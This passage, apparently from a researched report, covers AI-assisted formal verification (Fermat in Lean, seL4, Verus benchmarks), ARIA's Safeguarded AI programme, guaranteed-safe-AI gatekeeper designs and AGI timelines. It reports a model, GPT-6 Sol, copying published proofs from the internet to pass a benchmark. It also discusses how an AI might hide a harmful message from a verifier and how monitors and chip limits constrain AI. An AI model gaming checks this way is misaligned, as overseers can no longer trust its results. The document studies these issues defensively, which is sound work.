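A better technique is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical statisticians use for trials in which some patients outlive the study. It counts each case only for as long as anyone has observed it. None of the five methods became routine in under ten years. A did so at ten years, which leaves 4/5 not yet routine. E drops out of the calculation at 15 years, because nobody knows what happens to it after that. Of the three methods known to have taken at least 20 years, B became routine at 20, so the share not yet routine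 falls to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At 30 years C becomes routine and only D remains, which halves the share to 27%. A new method therefore has about a 47% chance of becoming routine within 20 years, and the median wait is 30 years. The completed cases alone would suggest a 67% chance, since two of the three took 20 years or less, and a median wait of 20 years.

The same correction applies to the real cases. The four lags to routine use average between 28 and 33 years, depending on which end of each range is used. Three methods described earlier have not become routine across the software industry: Hoare's proofs for everyday programs, after 57 years; VDM, after 52; and CompCert, after 20. Including the years elapsed so far for these three raises the average to between 35 and 37 years, which is a minimum because their lags are still growing. Someone else might choose different unfinished cases,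 and many failed ideas have left no record outside a few research papers.

Some successes are missing too, which has the opposite effect. One of Garavel's experts remarked that successful formal-methods tools usually get a new name, and another that secretive companies do not publish their successes. Compilers and relational databases spread quickly, but hardly anyone counts them among the successes. The missing successes are probably far fewer than the missing failures, because most research prototypes never find an outside user.

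Looking only at successes also makes causes harder to identify, since a condition they all share may be just as common among failures. Jones and Thomas chose British projects that they or close colleagues knew personally, partly because "cleaned-up success stories" can leave out important factors. Z at IBM's Hursley laboratory had much of what the successful methods had, including expert help and an important product to work on, but its use still faded.

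## How much can AI shorten the delay?

High costs kept many companies away from formal methods, and much of the cost of a full proof was expert labour. AI can now do a large share of that labour. In 2026, teams of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a command line) wrote computer-checked proofs of two famously difficult theorems in less than a month each. For software, the few available comparisons suggest that AI makes proof work three to five times as fast. The delay before industry uses a method shrinks by less than that, because writing proofs was only one cause of the delay.

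### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to write it in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq and Isabelle. He has a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof, which dozens of agents running its model Claude had written in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the proof's length as 13 million lines, about 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

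The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me. This platform links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see which statements are ready to prove. Peng also occasionally told the agents which theorem to prioritize.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents, a newer model, no Prove2Me and nobody directing the work. It took 28.7 hours and produced a proof one-seventh as long as the first run's. But the agents started with a list of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and with 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) already proved in the first run, so the difference in time is not a fair measure of how much the model had improved.

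The first run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and the second used about two billion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price the runs would have cost about $240,000 and $80,000, plus the charge for input tokens. Building and proving seL4 cost about $3.1 million.

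The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published proofs.

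People still did a good deal of this work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors. If all of them worked full time for the 24 days, they put in about three person-years, plus any preparation beforehand.

Both theorems suited AI better than most software does. Mathematicians had already worked out the proofs, and everyone agreed on what the theorems stated. For Fermat, a program could confirm that the agents had proved the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A company verifying a new product usually has no earlier proof to follow and no agreed statement to prove.

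Some of AI's output will make later proofs easier. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People and AI agents can import this version into new proofs. Software verification also needs such shared foundations, and building them took nine person-years of the work on seL4.

### From small programs to systems code

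*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether AI could write a program and its proof from a formal specification alone, using 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus (which verifies Rust programs) leave most of each proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints such as loop invariants. In Lean, the author usually has to supply more of the proof. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On the easier task of proving an existing Dafny program correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

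Most benchmarks of this kind use small, self-contained problems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. The average task has 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks. The model receives the code and the specification and has to write the proof.

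Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks at an average cost of $13.65 per task, or about $11,600 for the whole set. Human experts' proofs of the same tasks run to about 46,000 lines. Opus 4.5 cannot have achieved this result just by recalling published proofs, because it also proved 93% of the tasks from an operating system that was not yet public. Models also completed 33 proofs that the developers of one operating system had not finished.

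The tasks still contained some help. Where the human experts had used lemmas, the model received the statements of those lemmas, and choosing the right lemmas is often the hardest part of a proof. Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *SeVerus*, give the example of a short function that checks whether a list of numbers is in ascending order with no value appearing more than twice. The human proof needs 17 lemmas, including these three:

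- If three neighbouring elements are equal, their value occurs at least three times in the list.
- If a sorted list has no three equal neighbours, no value occurs more than twice.
- The number of times a value occurs in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each.

The first two depend on the third. An agent proving the function correct without help must think of such facts before it can prove them.

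When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success on the 460 affected tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost was $52. The hardest tasks came from Anvil, which verifies controllers for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. The model proved 41% of these, at $96 each.

Silva and colleagues tested newer models on six Rust projects in November 2026. For each of 60 targets, which were main theorems or functions, they created a series of levels. The first level has one missing proof, and the last has no supporting lemmas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, limited to $5 and four hours per attempt, solved the last level for 52 targets. The other eight each had at least 86 levels. Because the longest proofs contain most of the levels, Sol reliably solved only 35% of all levels. The longest target is a theorem that four Anvil controllers sharing a group of computers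 behave safely and eventually settle into a stable state. Its proof uses 655 lemmas and has 894 levels, and Sol reached level 23.

The $5 limit explains some of these failures. In one of the experiments, Sol often spent nearly the full amount even on successful attempts. But GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, never reached the limit in that experiment and had the same overall score, 35%. Neither result shows what a large team of agents could do with a large budget. The Fermat proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than Anvil's, and the agents that wrote it had thousands of times as much to spend.

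### AI on the seL4 proofs

Two groups have tested AI on the proofs of the seL4 kernel. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They gave it explanations of individual steps in existing seL4 proofs, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems it had not trained on. GPT-4 achieved the best earlier result, 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems.

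A month later He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached 77.6% on another set of seL4 theorems. An earlier system had managed less than 10% on that benchmark. Their method combines a small language model with Isabelle's older tools:

1. The model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step, and a set of fixed rules attempts to repair those that fail.
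3. Two programs search for counterexamples to the new goals. If they find one, the goal is false, and the system abandons that line of proof.
4. The system continues from the most promising goal left. If it gets stuck, it passes the remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an automatic proof tool.

Experts working with the system spent 71.1% less effort writing proofs on average, making them about 3.5 times as fast. The same reduction for seL4's original refinement proofs would remove 7.8 of their 11 person-years and cut the project's total by about a third, from 22.7 person-years to 14.9. Even this is probably optimistic for a new kernel, because in the experiment the theorems and many helpful lemmas already existed.

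A project in Lean gives a similar figure. Slides published by Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, report that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain contracts. With help from Claude, he finished 39,000 lines in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, this estimate implies a four- to fivefold speed-up. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

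### Will verification become ordinary?

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). His argument is mainly economic. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. AI makes the proofs cheaper, and its mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects any invalid step. AI also makes proofs more necessary, because people cannot carefully review all the code it writes.

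The 2026 results support the part of his argument about cost, and some evidence suggests that demand is growing too. In the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit programme, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes that AI analysis of code went from being a nuisance in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. If attackers can find bugs more cheaply, each remaining bug is likely to cost its owner more.

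Kleppmann himself pointed out that someone must still decide what to prove. In an example from the Lean slides, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The Lean version passed the library's test suite, and the AI proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, as long as the data fits within a size limit. This property is important, but a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would also have it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the output is smaller or that other programs can read it. The tests cover some of what the theorem leaves out, and a buyer would need to understand both to judge the proof's value.

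A large system's specification is harder to read. The Anvil controller tasks average 2,037 lines of specification. Kleppmann thinks AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. He considers the risk of mistranslation manageable, but the proof checker cannot detect such errors.

Agents also take shortcuts. In a preliminary run by Silva and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original projects in 11 attempts and copied their proofs. The researchers cut off internet access, and their checker rejected any submission that changed the program, weakened the specification or told Verus to accept a claim without proof. These checks relied on having an original to compare with, which a company lacks if it lets AI write the specification as well as the code.

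AI-written proofs may also be harder for people to maintain. Sol's proofs reproduced only 11% of the missing lemmas and generally contained more repeated passages than the human ones. This will matter less if AI also maintains the proofs.

Overcoming some technical obstacles will take new tools as well as better models. In Lean, the time it took to turn a program and its specification into statements to prove used to grow faster than the program's length. Lean's developers built a new framework, SymM, that keeps this time proportional to the length, at least on a test program of up to 1,000 repeated steps. They judged that without SymM, verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would be too slow.

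A verified component then has to work inside a larger product. Anjana Rajan, who led US policy on formal methods at the White House, warns in the summit programme that a whole system can be unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. Existing products also limit how fast a customer can switch. DornerWorks is developing a way to run all of a satellite's old flight software in a virtual machine on seL4 and move it out one application at a time, so the operator has a working system throughout.

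Certification depends on regulatory timetables. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from December 2027. In the meantime, European standards bodies are writing 41 standards for it. Faster proofs will not bring the 2027 date forward, but they could help a manufacturer have its evidence ready sooner.

Martin Dehnel-Wild of the seL4 company Kry10 is more optimistic. He thinks formal methods are finally ready for real products and that AI is rapidly making them easier to start using. He calls the remaining obstacles "largely self-inflicted", and blames exaggerated promises, unpleasant tools and researchers who stay in the lab instead of supporting customers. AI-written proofs would not fix most of these problems.

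### Which companies have changed course?

There is still little evidence that companies are adopting verification because of AI. The Lean slides list several large users, but not all of them adopted it because of AI. Amazon's cloud division has a service that protects personal data in statistics, using verified code that its developers described in 2025. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying it in Lean. Son Ho, who works on the project, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." According to the slides, a tool called Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, made this practical.

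A team at Google is building Anneal, a verification tool for "unsafe" Rust, the parts of a program where the compiler's usual memory checks do not fully apply. Programmers write Lean specifications in the comments of their code. The team designed Anneal for AI agents, and one of Google's agents has used it to write unsafe Rust and prove the code sound. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers have started Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code, partly with AI.

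Anneal and Signal Shot show that engineers expect AI to help, but both were still under way in June 2026, so neither is yet an example of a company shipping a verified product because AI made the proof affordable. There may be unpublished examples, and Kleppmann's prediction is only a year old.

### The arithmetic of partial acceleration

Of the 17 years in Redwine and Riddle's average, 7.5 came after a developed technology existed, which leaves 9.5 for research and development. If AI makes the first stage *a* times as fast and the second *b* times as fast, the total in years is

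T = 9.5/a + 7.5/b

A tenfold speed-up of the first stage alone would cut the total to 0.95 + 7.5, or about 8.5 years, making the whole process only twice as fast. Even if research took no time, 7.5 years would remain.

| Speed of research and development | Adoption at the old speed | Adoption twice as fast | Adoption five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.0 years | 13.3 years | 11.0 years |
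| 3.5 times as fast | 10.2 years | 6.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times as fast | 8.5 years | 4.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Instant | 7.5 years | 3.8 years | 1.5 years |

Once research is ten times as fast, speeding it up any further saves less than a year, while doubling the speed of adoption saves almost four years.

Neither stage is likely to speed up evenly. If AI makes only half of the research stage ten times as fast and adoption takes as long as before, the total is 12.7 years. Adoption also includes work AI can do, such as writing drivers, manuals and production versions of a tool. If AI makes all of the research and half of the adoption stage ten times as fast, while the other half, which depends on customers and regulators, takes as long as before, the total is 5.1 years.

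The result also depends on how much of the delay comes before the proof. The seL4 project took five years to complete its proof, and seL4 took 15 more to reach a mass-produced car. A tenfold speed-up of the first part would have cut the total from 20 years to 15.5. Abstract interpretation took 28 years to lead to Astrée's proof for the A340 and 15 more to become a standard part of Airbus's process. The same speed-up would have cut the total from 43 years to about 18, but that estimate is too optimistic because some of the 28 years were spent waiting for faster computers.

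The evidence for these numbers is uneven. The 17 and 7.5 years are averages from a small sample of completed cases. The speed-up of 3.5 comes from He and colleagues' experiment, and Sergey's estimate for Move is slightly higher. Both figures cover only proof writing, which is one part of developing a new method. The tenfold speed-up of the whole research stage is an assumption. It is reasonable to consider because Anthropic notes that recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis produced new mathematics, but nobody has measured how much faster AI makes the invention of a formal method. No data support any particular speed-up of adoption.

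Kleppmann's prediction is mostly about adoption. Lean, Verus and Isabelle already exist, so their research stage is largely over, and AI helps mainly by making them cheaper to use. If price was what held customers back, adoption could become much faster. For example, AI could produce many more drop-in replacements like the verified cryptographic code in Firefox and Chrome. For products that need a new certificate or a redesign, the 7.5 years may be a better estimate.

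## What would provable AI safety research leave behind if its main goal fails?

The best-known plan for provable AI safety is to put a powerful AI system behind a checker that lets through only the outputs it can prove safe. Critics doubt that this can work for general AI, and supporters partly agree. But supporters also name several benefits the research could bring even if the plan fails. Some, such as verified software, already exist as products and would keep improving without safety research. Others, such as chips with provable limits on their use, depend more on that research and are still mostly proposals.

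### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it will not.

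Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a water tank. It can add up to 5 litres a minute, and the specification requires the level to stay between 10 and 100 litres. Nobody knows exactly how much water people will use, so the world model gives only a range of 2 to 4 litres a minute. If the tank holds 98 litres and the AI proposes adding 4, the level a minute later will be between 98 and 100 litres, so the verifier accepts the proposal. If the AI proposes adding 5, the level could reach 101, so the verifier rejects it and a simple backup controller takes over. The check does not depend on how the AI chose its proposal.

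In a related proposal, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains that an AI could write both a tool and the proof that the tool meets its specification. People would not have to understand either, because a program of only 350 lines can check the proof. An AI that cannot write the tool directly could first learn the task, and another program could then extract the method it learned. In what Tegmark calls a toy example, he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python, and proved in the language Dafny that the resulting program adds all numbers correctly.

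### The dispute over general AI

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argued that the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine their behaviour, are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion of them. Proving things about a world model instead only moves the problem, he said, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in an essay on formal verification's limits. In the tank example, if people take only 1 litre in some minute, adding 4 litres to 98 makes the tank overflow, even though the proof was correct. Dickson also expects AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification, which are harder. Enough help might come only with superintelligence, which would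 be too late.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is right. If the tank's model allowed for anywhere from 1 to 4 litres being used, the verifier would let the AI add at most 3 litres to the 98 already there, and the tank would not overflow. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and switch to the backup controller when they differ. AI assistants could help people write the models and find gaps in the specifications. A clever AI might hide a harmful message in an answer that passes the check. But if the verifier also proves that only one answer is acceptable, the AI can only give or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information.

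The reply answers the objection about weights, since the verifier can check outputs without analysing the network that produced them. It is less convincing about world models, because nobody can prove that a model includes everything important. The co-author accepts that the scheme suits only areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, had already written that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible". The reply defends a large collection of special-purpose systems, built with the help of a contained general AI. Hatfield-Dodds still objects that such systems will not match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using general AI directly and will still need another way to make it safe.

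### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for a test of these ideas. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the budget is £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, and will end in late 2027. It originally had three parts:

- tools for writing world models and checking proofs
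- machine learning research to train AI systems that could use the tools
- trial applications in areas such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials

ARIA (2024) noted that balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. The programme's designers also hoped successful trials would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one for the tank.

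Work started on all three parts. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised another £14.2 million for software developers to build the tools. Nine teams were preparing applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for the machine learning research, and the deadline to apply was 1 October 2025.

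It never awarded that grant. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each new AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It later also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, but let existing projects finish. It chose cybersecurity as its main application.

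The programme also moved away from its political aim. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he had become an adviser. In that month's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA has thus made software that can withstand attack, a fallback payoff, its main objective for the rest of the programme.

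Under ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), teams of typically two to four people use AI to build and verify a piece of security software in six weeks. A separate red team then spends a week trying to break it, in case the specification overlooked something. After a week of review, the original team chooses a new target. Each team has time for about eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or about £1.6 million in all, roughly half of a typical grant.

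By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight of these projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software to contain AI agents. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, so they can have completed only one cycle. The programme page describes the results of one earlier project in detail. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing products with industrial partners. These early results are useful but fall well short of a verified AI system in daily use.

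### How mature are the by-products?

The table places six fallback payoffs on Redwine and Riddle's scale, which runs from basic research (1) to popularization (6). The phase given for each payoff is a rough judgement.

| Payoff | Phase in late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software that resists AI-driven attacks | 5–6 for the best existing components, 3–4 for AI-written proofs of new ones | Verified cryptography in browsers, seL4 in cars; ARIA's new projects |
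| Specification and proof tools | 5 for Lean, 1–3 for ARIA's tools | Lean's users at Amazon and Microsoft; ARIA's theory and software teams |
| Chips with provable limits on use | 2 | Proposed designs |
| Proved checks on DNA synthesizers | 1–2 | Proposals |
| Verified AI controllers in narrow domains | 3 | Trial projects and small test problems |
| Verification of small neural networks | 4 | Working tools, an annual contest and test problems from industry |

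### Verified software and the tools to make it

ARIA's call cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Defenders who rely on repairs have to find every such bug before an attacker does, while a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose data now travels over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

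The benefit is limited even if every proof succeeds. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on the software alone. The rest involves methods such as tricking employees or tampering with a supplier's products, which a proof about code does not prevent.

Existing proof tools work well for programs, but they aren't enough for a world model. Even the water tank combines a computer's decisions, a continuous flow and uncertain demand, which engineers usually describe in different mathematical languages. ARIA's theory teams are trying to create one framework for all of them. Ammann compares this goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of modern databases.

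Other ARIA teams are working on the software around this framework. One goal is a database that many AI agents can use at once and that stores a theorem only if it has a valid proof. Another is an interface that shows people surprising consequences of a specification, so they can spot mistakes before anyone relies on it. The interface may be the most useful of these tools, because people will still have to check specifications when AI writes the proofs. Most of the software is still in development, and the theory is at an earlier stage.

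### Chips and DNA synthesizers

Supporters have proposed AI chips that work only in certain places, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Chips could also provide evidence about how their owners use them. The reply to the critics gives the example of a computing centre proving that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations. The centre could do this without giving away commercial secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rival companies or countries could then check that an agreement was being kept without trusting each other.

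Chip makers already verify that their circuits work correctly, but a limit on how a chip is used must also withstand an owner's attempts to remove it. Dickson asked how anyone would know that a machine matches the one in the proof and has no back door or manufacturing defect. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication, with hardware mechanisms such as the proposed flexHEG design, but accepts that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. ARIA's cybersecurity programme also covers hardware, but its aim there is to make chips secure rather than to restrict their owners.

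How hard a proof is depends on what it has to show. A DNA synthesizer, for example, makes DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Proving that the machine checks every order against a list of known pathogens and refuses any match mainly requires verifying software. Proving that it will never make anything harmful requires a reliable way to predict harm from a DNA sequence, which Hatfield-Dodds says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

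The reply proposes a test between these two. It would model whether any protein encoded by the sequence could help a virus enter a human cell, by comparing it with each protein on the cell's surface. Like a sound program analyser, the test would raise false alarms and block some useful gene therapies. A database of antibodies would then provide a defence against the sequences that people still needed to make. The co-author admits the whole system is too hard for current technology. It would also miss other dangers, such as a gene for a toxin or a virus that attacks crops.

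### Controllers for narrow domains

Engineers have long proved properties of conventional control software, such as that of Line 14 of the Paris metro. An AI controller might run a power grid or a supply chain more efficiently, but its behaviour is harder to predict. One solution is to pair the AI with a simple, trusted backup. The verifier then only has to show, a few steps at a time, that the AI will not take the system into a state from which the backup cannot recover.

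So far the evidence comes mostly from small problems. In one test, a tool has to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, and the network involved has only 275 parameters. Only four tools entered a 2026 contest for neural networks that control physical systems. ARIA also decided not to fund a second round of physical applications, which removed one route from trial to product. HASH's work on supply chains continues, but its products would mostly advise people, who can reject a bad recommendation.

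### Neural network verification

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, typically that an image classifier will give the same answer if each pixel changes slightly. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early tool in 2010. A better-known one, Reluplex, followed in 2017 and could check networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, each with about 13,000 parameters.

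Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval analysis gives an output range of −1 to 2. The true range is 0 to 1. Interval analysis does not account for both terms depending on the same x, and this weakness also caused false alarms in early versions of abstract interpretation.

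Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1 the output equals x, and above 1 it is 1. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may have up to 2ⁿ cases. The leading tools therefore compute bounds that track how values depend on the inputs, and split the range only where these bounds are too loose.

VNN-COMP has compared tools for verifying neural networks every year since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was not worthwhile. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change.

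Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. The main transformer test in the contest uses two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the test's designers deliberately made these networks shallow and narrow, with only two or three layers. Both classify only about 60% of images correctly. A language model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, is about 40,000 times as large. There is also no agreed specification for what a language model should do, while the rule for an image classifier, "the classification must not change", is easy to write down.

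Industry has shown some interest. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed test problems based on networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last, as a realistic example for future avionics. But supplying test problems is far from relying on a proof in a certified aircraft, and Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification "an open problem".

### Which payoffs need safety research?

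Verified software would come without any research on provable AI safety. seL4 and verified code in browsers existed years before the guaranteed safe AI paper, and companies such as Microsoft and Google now have commercial reasons to produce more. Similarly, ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant because it expected AI companies to develop the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's cybersecurity projects may still bring verified software sooner, especially for shared infrastructure that no single company wants to pay for.

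Work on neural network verification also goes on independently of provable AI safety research. The field is more than a decade older than the guaranteed safe AI paper, and AI is making its tools easier to build. A team of two at Stony Brook University built vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Work on verified controllers is also independent, because makers of aircraft and industrial equipment want them for their own products. However, these companies have less reason to develop a general framework for world models.

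That framework and the tools for checking its specifications depend much more on safety research. Chips with limits on their use may depend on it most. Few customers want to buy a chip that restricts how they use it, so demand would have to come from governments or from agreements between rivals. DNA synthesizers fall in between. Health authorities have good reasons to want orders screened whatever happens in AI, but they might accept ordinary software without a proof.

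The by-products that depend most on provable AI safety research are therefore also the least mature. If these early ideas succeed, the research deserves credit for most of their value. It deserves credit for verified software only to the extent that the software arrives sooner or covers more systems than it would have without the research.

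## Could those payoffs arrive in time if advanced AI comes soon?

Whether a fallback payoff arrives in time depends on how many more years it needs and when its deadline falls. Several prominent forecasters now expect AI that can do most human cognitive work within about one to five years, while others expect it around 2040 or later. If the median estimate for a payoff's deadline is five years from now, then at the historical pace, a payoff that is still only a proposal has about a 9% chance of arriving in time, and a nearly finished one has about a 76% chance.

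### Forecasts for advanced AI

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, which means about 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier that year he had said three to five years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

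Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, uses two definitions of AGI, which The Decoder explains in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis expects something very similar to full AGI sooner than that.

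The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the fastest progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

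Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of AI helping this much by November was below 4% under even the project's most aggressive model. The group's methods now give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

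Other people changed their forecasts at about the same time. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

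Some people still expect advanced AI to take longer. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, cites the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

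In autumn 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but the answers are 69 years apart, so the researchers' dates depended heavily on the wording.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. Applying the same factor to Hassabis's two to three years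 gives two to nine years, although a rule based on six-month predictions may not apply to longer ones.

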